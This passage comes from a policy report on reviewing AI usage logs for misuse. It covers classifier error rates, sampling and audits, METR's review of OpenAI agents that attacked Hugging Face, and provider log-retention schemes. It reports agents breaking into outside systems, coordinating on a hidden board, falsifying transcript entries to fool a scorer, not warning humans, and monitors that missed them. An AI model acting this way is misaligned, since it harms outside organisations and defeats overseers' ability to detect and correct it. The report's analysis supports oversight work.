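| Misuse ten times as rare | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,700 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.01% | 891 | 1,000 | 47% | 315 |
| False-alarm rate of 1% | 891 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 16,800 |

If misuse were ten times as rare, staff would still have nearly as much to read, because almost everything they read is a false alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would save more than four-fifths of the work. Raising the first classifier's recall from 99 to 100 per cent would find only nine more cases.

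The example's first classifier is better than most of those Kramár and colleagues tested for cyber misuse. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6 per cent of short, plain requests for help with an attack. At those rates, about 820 true flags and 70,000 false ones would remain after the second stage in the example, and reading them would take about 11,800 hours a day. Another of their probes flagged only 0.1 per cent of ordinary coding requests, but it missed nearly 10 per cent of the plain attack requests.

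Harder cases produced far more errors. The selected probe flagged 6.7 per cent of innocent questions about computer security, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. It missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of those that another model had disguised inside a story. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some test examples have the wrong labels, which would make the classifiers look worse than they are. Still, someone trying to avoid detection should expect a better than one in a hundred chance of succeeding.

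The second stage in the example may be optimistic too. At Anthropic's live rate of 0.05 per cent, a billion conversations would produce 500,000 flags a day, not 11,000. But that system is used to decide which answers to block. A provider that wanted people to read the flags could send them only the highest-scoring ones, though this would miss more misuse. A second classifier is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's, which is one reason to combine the two types.

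Reviewers can also save time by combining related flags before reading them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test on computer-security logs with 422,509 events a day. Detectors that need little computing power produced 4,732 warning signals from these events, and the system merged related signals into 85 alerts for a language model to assess. Another 21 rare, severe signals bypassed the model. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false.

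Precision was roughly 95 per cent in the test and 8 per cent in the example, partly because real problems were much more common in the test, at about one genuine alert per 10,000 events. A provider could copy the merging step by grouping flags by account, letting a reviewer dismiss a novelist's fifty violent scenes in one go.

In the same study, the recall of one method fell from 62 to 58 per cent when some records arrived hours late and 2 per cent never arrived. Those losses were accidental, and an insider who could choose which 2 per cent went missing could do much more damage.

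### Reading a random sample

A reviewer could skip the classifiers and read a random sample, which works well for measuring how common something is. OpenAI uses a 0.1 per cent sample of users to track how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). If 10 per cent of a sample of a million conversations were about tutoring, the margin of error would be less than a tenth of a percentage point.

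A sample is much worse at finding a particular person. Suppose a reviewer reads a random share *s* of all conversations, and a campaign consists of *k* conversations. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − *s* of escaping, so they all escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If a reviewer reads a 0.1 per cent sample, the chance of catching at least one conversation from a campaign of 50 is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the reviewer would have to read 5.8 per cent of all conversations, or 58 million a day in the example above.

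Detecting cross-session misuse takes more than one conversation, and a 0.1 per cent sample has only about a 0.12 per cent chance of containing two or more of the 50. Sampling whole accounts would help, since the reviewer would see everything a chosen account had done. But each account would still have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being chosen, and even a campaign spread over 29 accounts, like the Bangladeshi one, would have a 97 per cent chance of escaping review altogether.

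A sample of this size also cannot measure very rare misuse accurately. A 0.1 per cent sample of the example's billion conversations would contain one case of misuse on average, and none on about 37 per cent of days. If reviewers recognised every case they saw and found none in a million conversations, they could be 95 per cent confident only that there were fewer than about 3,000 cases that day. Reading the sample would take about 167,000 hours, roughly 90 times as long as reading the flags from the two classifiers, which contain 891 cases.

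Random samples can still reveal fairly common classifier errors, as they did when Anthropic checked its classifiers with Clio. *Constitutional Classifiers* used 5,000 randomly chosen conversations to measure how often Anthropic's first system refused requests that Claude would otherwise have answered. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

### Looking harder where the risk is higher

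A reviewer can concentrate on the conversations most likely to involve misuse, rather than reading at random or screening everything equally. These might come from new accounts, customers with access to the most dangerous capabilities, or people who share payment details with a banned user. Providers may already have some of this information, because Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practices among large AI developers, lists identity checks and access levels that vary by user among the common safeguards.

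Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of conversations in the example contained 60 per cent of the misuse. Running the same two classifiers on those 10 million conversations would produce about 535 true flags and 100 false ones, a precision of 84 per cent. Reading the flagged conversations would take about 106 hours a day. The review would miss the 400 cases outside the group and 65 within it.

That is probably too favourable, because the innocent conversations in a high-risk group are often the ones that classifiers wrongly flag. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected was nearly ten times as likely to flag an innocent security question as an ordinary coding request. With ten times as many false alarms, precision in the high-risk group would fall to 35 per cent, though the reading would still take only about 256 hours.

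The bigger problem is that the reviewer has to know where to look. Someone who learns the criteria for high-risk conversations can avoid meeting them, and an insider may have helped write them. If the criteria treat employees or long-standing customers as safe, the review will rarely find misuse by either. The reviewer should therefore also review a random sample of the supposedly low-risk conversations to see whether the criteria miss a common kind of misuse.

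### How much data an audit needs

How much data an outside auditor needs depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks as auditors. They varied each network's access to the audited model's internal activity, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size.

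Goyal and colleagues use "data" to mean test queries and the model's answers, not records of what customers did. They mention deployment logs only as a possible addition in future work. Their results therefore don't establish what share of a usage log a reviewer needs, but they do show when more examples help.

In the first task, the network estimated how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. This is a difference between two averages, so it suits sampling. With a reasonably large network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

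The second task was to tell whether a language model's answer was a lie. Goyal and colleagues scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). They ran stored transcripts through the models again to recover the internal activity. On average, a network given 3,000 transcripts but no internal activity scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 scored by one given 100 transcripts and the activity of a single internal layer. A network given both 3,000 transcripts and the layer's activity scored 0.98.

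These scores fell sharply on kinds of lies that the networks hadn't seen in training. Even with the most data and full access, the average was 0.67, and extra transcripts often lowered it slightly. A detector trained on past misuse could likewise do worse on new kinds. AUROC also doesn't reflect the base rate, so even a detector that scores 0.98 could produce mostly false alarms when misuse is one in a million.

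The third task bears most directly on whether an outsider can trust a company's records. The network had to detect when a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question. When it saw only the final answers, it did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it had. It did better when it could see the model's internals, but beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little. The models were tiny and gave yes-or-no answers, and a swapped paragraph from a chatbot would often be easier to spot. But a company could also submit plausible false records, and a reviewer who has only the company's copy could read every line without noticing.

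## Outside reviewers and the logs of the Hugging Face intrusion

The closest published case to an outside review of an AI company's logs came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability at the time. It then let three outsiders study records of what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, and the third came from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

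The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many of them found an improvised message board where agents swapped advice on cheating. The reviewers had the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts, which contain each agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works.

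### How OpenAI chose the logs

OpenAI limited the reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, how they worked together, and whether they hid anything. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

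The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI's staff selected it. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice, so they spent six days on its premises.

| Visit | Transcripts supplied | How OpenAI selected them | Message-board entries | Reading limit (tokens a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the intrusion | 150,000, then 1.2 million | 40 million |
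| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added a search for agents that had used the main board | 1.2 million | 400 million |

By the second visit, the reviewers suspected that they were missing most of the relevant transcripts. To test this, they picked random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the authors of only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

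OpenAI then supplied the larger set, and the reviewers repeated the test with 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six only to an agent. They estimate that the final set contains a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The rest is missing because many transcripts have short gaps or end early.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the missing transcripts. The reviewers had asked for a broader set on 3 August but offered to go ahead without it, and OpenAI accepted because gathering the data would have taken much longer. Still, staff who searched for signs of a break-in had left out most of the relevant activity, apparently by accident. If the review had ended after two days, as planned, nobody outside OpenAI would have known how much was missing. Someone reviewing customers' logs would also want a second record, such as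 billing data, to check the logs against.

Even the final transcripts lacked the time of each action, which a usage log should contain. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times with the days and computing power available. The reviewers estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the current time, and tested the method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Reading the logs with OpenAI's model

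The three reviewers could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched the whole set for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance. More agents then studied the highest-rated entries and some chosen at random, and wrote up what they found. The reviewers read selected extracts and many of the board's messages themselves.

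METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, compared with a twentieth of a cent per conversation for Clio in 2024. The comparison is rough, because an agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer than a chat and the credits also paid for work on the message board. But a provider could probably afford this method only for transcripts that cheaper screening had already flagged.

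The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the reviewers didn't have time to read everything from some of the sweeps. The reviewers also caught serious mistakes in the agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed the falsified transcript entries altogether.

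GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second then suggested the first had exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

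Using this model was also awkward because it had taken part in the attack. METR estimates that about 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on an unreleased research model. The reviewers noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but say they might not have caught one. A model from another developer would have avoided this particular conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model or an open-weight one process its internal records.

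Even complete logs don't guarantee that reviewers will detect misuse. In research reported in November 2026, auditors with full transcripts were only slightly better than chance at detecting planted sabotage.

### What the reviewers could publish

The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. Their private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers state at the top of the public version that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

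METR accepted the free credits but no payment. This removes one source of pressure, though METR still needs to be invited again. METR acknowledges that its staff worried about discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Its account shows how a company can influence reviewers without paying or threatening them.

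The arrangement allowed the reviewers some independence. OpenAI commented on several drafts, but the reviewers published findings that differ from OpenAI's, without having seen its report. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming. OpenAI's decision to supply the larger set of transcripts greatly improved the work, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first visit.

### What they found

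The reviewers counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused. The reviewers searched every transcript for agents that considered warning a human. They found between three and six, but none of them gave a warning.

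The board let agents organise projects that none could have completed alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. The reviewers learned this by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They could do this properly only once they had nearly all the transcripts.

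OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026). The reviewers added much more about how the agents worked together and gave a different account of the agents' motive. OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

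Agents on the board had worked out the correct flags within hours. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped records on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

METR's explanation is more convincing for these agents, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), comes close to this explanation. It calls the search for solutions "a primary driver", but reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. The difference matters because hiding the answers better might stop an agent that wants to steal them, but it wouldn't stop one that is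 trying to fool the scorer.

METR's evidence about motive has a weakness, because it comes from the agents' reasoning text, much of it summarised by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's and METR's accounts also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, while METR found falsified entries, all apparently small tests, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts OpenAI supplied.

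These findings provide little evidence about how well outsiders could find misuse in ordinary customer traffic. The reviewers already knew that an attack had happened, when it took place and where the agents had been communicating. More than half of the agents on the board had joined in, so the reviewers didn't have to find one harmful conversation among a million innocent ones. The transcripts also came from agents under test, so the reviewers didn't have to protect the privacy of millions of customers.

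The dates and questions in the agreement also excluded other incidents, so METR's reviewers could answer all seven of their questions correctly without learning about them. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier incident in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*, Reuters also reported that six sets of independent investigators had found agents using more than ten websites that OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

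### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI had records of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, but it says its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the evaluations involved. These monitors are programs that scan agents' reasoning and actions for misbehaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI used them on many training runs and most internal coding work.

Staff had also seen several warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents on ExploitGym using an improvised board, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led OpenAI to take the affected service offline and rebuild it. But the leaders handling that incident didn't know about the board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's technical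 report. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. A separate alert on 19 July started the investigation in which OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

More monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this very attack, so that result may overstate how well the monitors would detect the next one. The earlier alerts show that detection isn't enough if the people who see a warning don't understand it or can't get the test stopped. An outside reviewer with continuous access might have connected the signs from May, June and July, but would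 still have needed someone at OpenAI with the authority to act.

The delay was much longer in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

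OpenAI must have kept some usable record of the June run, because it discovered the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the revelations about Hugging Face prompted this review. OpenAI recorded the breach nearly eight weeks after it happened, most likely because nobody had examined that run for this kind of behaviour. If OpenAI had deleted the run's record after 30 days, as it normally does with API customers' conversations, the record would have been gone by 18 July, before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion.

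Logging had little to do with the next four weeks of delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. OpenAI eventually emailed a public inbox for security tips, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

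OpenAI has since begun real-time monitoring of models in training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the monitoring allowed the company to alert the New South Wales state government to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had also changed its disclosure policy, so the monitoring may not be the only reason for the quick alert.

OpenAI is reviewing test runs going back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, and its own models do much of the work. The review uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The review comes closer to covering everything than METR's work did, but OpenAI holds the records, chooses what to search for and decides what to report.

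Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what share of such breaches the search would miss.

### Who could do this routinely

METR wants AI companies to log incidents like these systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers run those investigations, or at least review them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and the companies that deploy their agents keep activity logs and give them to incident investigators on request. Both proposals would make a review like METR's easier to arrange, but they rely on someone noticing an incident first, which can take a long time, as the Medicare breach shows.

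A reviewer who worked at the company all year would not have to wait for an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could have months, compared with METR's six days, and could learn how the company stores data. But these pledges don't by themselves entitle evaluators to read customers' usage logs, and an evaluator whose job is to test new models could do most of it without seeing any customer conversations.

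*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels that can be used to compare such arrangements. They range from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's review would rank near the bottom because it was short and relied on records that OpenAI selected. The highest level would be much closer to the safeguard in this report, since an auditor can hardly rule out deception while the company decides which records to supply. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide, but they don't give anyone a right to see usage logs.

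The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes a role for an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor couldn't use it to make a company hand over usage logs.

A legal audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, could solve one of METR's problems, because the company would no longer decide whether to be reviewed. It would not necessarily solve the problem of access to the usage logs. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety policies by reading the policies, interviewing staff and examining test results, without opening the logs. The requirement would lead to regular outside review of the logs only if the law or the auditor's terms required access to them and let the auditor choose what to read.

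Australia is considering a different kind of duty, to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Such a duty could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI had the evidence without yet knowing there was anything to report.

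## Who keeps the logs of the most capable models

METR's reviewers studied transcripts from OpenAI's own tests, which gave customers no reason to object. In June 2026, however, Anthropic began to keep 30 days of customers' conversations with its most capable models, and customers objected. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some business customers an alternative in which the customer stores the log, a program searches it, and the provider's staff learn little beyond the fact that it has found something.

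Many of these customers had no stored log before June, so the new arrangements record more of their use. But the provider's staff can't read that record, and neither can anyone independent of both the provider and the customer.

### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to "Covered Models", the company's term for models it considers capable enough to need extra precautions. Its help page *Covered Models* lists six as of 24 November, three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to partners Anthropic has approved.

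The rule also applies to the models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a customer can't avoid it by buying access there. It affected organisations with zero data retention. It made no difference to people who use Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Those organisations could keep their old terms for older models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that, to use Fable, a customer of Anthropic's own API turns on retention for a single workspace, a part of its account with separate settings. A law firm could therefore use Fable for marketing and an older Claude model for clients' files, but it would then be using the weaker model for its most sensitive work.

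Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the company's reasons for keeping logs. One is to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A provider can see the pattern only if it keeps the attempts and compares them.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged it for possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log it calls "tamper-proof" and says the reviewers can't suppress or modify the entries. It deletes the conversations automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

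Anthropic keeps flagged conversations longest, but many of them may be innocent, because most flags are false when misuse is rare.

Eligible customers can see when Anthropic's staff have opened their conversations. According to *Access Transparency*, Anthropic's guide to this feature, each log entry gives the message, the department of the person who read it and the reason. The only reasons Anthropic allows are a safety or policy investigation and an incident that affects the customer's organisation. Anthropic also tells the customer if it keeps a conversation beyond the normal period.

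These access records help protect customers from curious or careless staff. They cover only the occasions when someone opened a stored conversation, so they don't show that the usage log itself is complete. Anthropic's promise about tampering also covers only the reviewers, and an engineer who runs the logging system might have more power over the log than a reviewer does.

### Why regulated firms objected

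In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes an Anthropic report which predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models. By then, critics of the rule included David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also raised concerns, although his company sells access to Claude.

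Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the most detailed account of the objections. A bank that lets Anthropic store its conversations has to treat Anthropic as one more company with access to confidential data. It must tell its own customers, change contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the training and clearance that the firms' own staff have to read such material.

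The firms were less worried about monitoring itself. They have long monitored their own employees, and according to Anthropic they wanted help monitoring AI agents too, as long as the automated monitoring met their regulators' standards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that they objected to who would review the logs and never to the review itself.

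That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is one-sided. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. It also chose which of their comments to publish. Small firms and firms that want no log anywhere may see the matter differently. It would help to know how many customers turned retention on in June, how many stayed with older models and how many went to a competitor, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include those numbers.

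If the banks' objections are typical, they are also a problem for independent review. A bank that struggled to accept Anthropic holding its data would have to accept the third-party reviewer too, with another round of notices and contracts. The reviewer's staff would need clearance for the same legal, financial and medical material.

On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The company gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable until EFS was ready. In late November it still offered zero retention for customers' internal business applications, by then on Fable 5.2 as well, and reserved the right to withdraw the offer. Its real-time classifiers continued to check these customers' traffic.

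Under the temporary exemption, a thief with an exempt bank's key could have used Fable without leaving any stored conversations for Anthropic to search. This was a risk even though a large bank is unlikely to plan a cyberattack itself. One of Anthropic's reasons for storing data was that criminals had stolen or misused business customers' credentials.

### A stolen key under Anthropic's system

EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. It has three optional parts: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer controls, and review that involves no Anthropic staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

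Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank that has chosen all three. The thief uses it to have Claude plan a break-in at another company, and divides the work into small jobs that look like ordinary security research. The case would go roughly as follows:

1. **Real-time check.** Anthropic's classifiers check each exchange as it happens. They let most of the jobs through, because each looks harmless.
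2. **Log entry.** The system writes an encrypted record to the bank's cloud storage, and the provider deletes its temporary copies. The record may include the prompt, the output and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank has to keep it for 30 days.
3. **Scan.** Software searches the stored records for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that it does this in "occasional 15-minute scans". It might pick up that a key which normally summarises loan applications is now probing another company's network.
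4. **Alert.** The software creates a report called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, lists its contents: the type of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the suspicious transcripts. It contains no prompts or outputs. The bank's security team receives it, and Anthropic gets an alert of its own without the text.
5. **Action.** The bank investigates and, if it agrees that someone has stolen the key, cancels it. It reports back to Anthropic within seven calendar days.

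The bank can in some ways investigate better than Anthropic could, because its staff know which of their programs should be using the key, when, and for what work. When the French-speaking activist used stolen keys, for example, the keys' owners could have checked which requests were their own.

If a stolen key stayed active for seven days, a thief who sent one request a second could send about 600,000 requests. A competent security team would presumably cancel the key on the first day, and Anthropic might block it sooner, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what the company does while it waits for the customer's answer.

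It is also unclear how the bank's staff read the suspicious conversations. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. But Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Perhaps the bank is meant to look up the identification numbers in its own application logs. It would then need to have kept separate copies of the conversations there, and a thief who connected from his own computer would have left no record in those logs.

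The design works less well when a thief has keys from several companies. Each company would receive alerts only about the activity on its own keys. Anthropic would have the alerts from all of them and might suspect a connection, but its staff couldn't compare the conversations. Anthropic traced and warned the victims itself after the GTG-1002 campaign. With EFS, the company whose key was stolen would have to do much of that work, and it has less reason to trace harm to strangers.

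EFS also doesn't cover all use of Claude. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the Messages API, the main channel for sending prompts to Claude. It doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of large batches of requests, the containers in which Claude runs code or the session data of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running AI agents. Workspaces set up for American health-privacy rules can't use EFS. The omission of agents and code execution is important because Anthropic presents EFS partly as a way to detect agents that act beyond their users' intentions.

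### The same key under OpenAI's system

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August and planned to start rolling it out in September. By late November its developer guide listed the system among the retention options for approved customers. If the bank used an OpenAI model instead, the theft would leave a similar trail:

1. OpenAI's existing safeguards check each interaction separately and let most of the thief's requests through.
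2. OpenAI discards the prompt and the response once it has processed the request. The text remains in storage that the bank controls, which it must set up before it can use this option.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns.
4. If they identify a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of the activity and its severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank investigates in its own systems and can appeal.

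OpenAI therefore has to decide with very little information. A signal that means "cyberattack, high severity" could refer to the thief or to the bank's own security team testing its defences. If OpenAI blocks the key at once, it may stop the theft but also shut down a service the bank's customers depend on. The thief can carry on, however, if OpenAI waits to ask the bank first.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out that OpenAI gave few details about false alarms when it announced the system. OpenAI says that customers who want to appeal can choose to share relevant information, but a bank whose service is down may feel pressure to hand over the kind of text it joined the scheme to protect.

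In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said the two companies differed over who holds the evidence. In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. He added that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, as CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports. By November, Anthropic had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for customers who use EFS. The clearest remaining difference is in the last step, where Anthropic asks the customer to investigate and report back, while OpenAI decides on enforcement itself based on the signal.

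OpenAI has two further arrangements that it can impose on particular customers who would otherwise have zero retention. OpenAI describes all three in its developer guide:

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps | Who at OpenAI may read it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | No prompts or responses | Nobody | The customer chooses it, with OpenAI's approval |
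| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs of flagged content and a sample of requests | Nobody, unless the law requires human review | OpenAI withdraws zero retention for a model, after written notice |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Human reviewers | OpenAI needs it to investigate or prevent a severe risk, after written notice |

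Private Retention is the closest of these to Anthropic's original rule because the provider stores the data. But its record is much less complete and may include too little of a campaign spread across sessions to reveal the pattern. OpenAI doesn't give the sample size in the guide.

### Who runs the scan and who could stop it

The customer's encryption keys protect the stored conversations from people, but a scanning program must be able to decrypt the text to find patterns in it. The text's privacy therefore depends on what the program does with it and who controls the program.

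Under EFS, who keeps the logs depends on where the customer bought access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through a service that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. OpenAI is less explicit about where its automated systems run. It says the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls and that these systems "return" a signal, which suggests they may run there too.

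Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, described the arrangement by saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank still has to trust that Anthropic's software reports only what Anthropic has promised. Even if the bank could inspect the software, Anthropic might release a new version the following week. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, includes software updates among the challenges for systems of this kind, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part of the system has to trust. Sealed processors that can prove which program they are running might reduce the need for trust.

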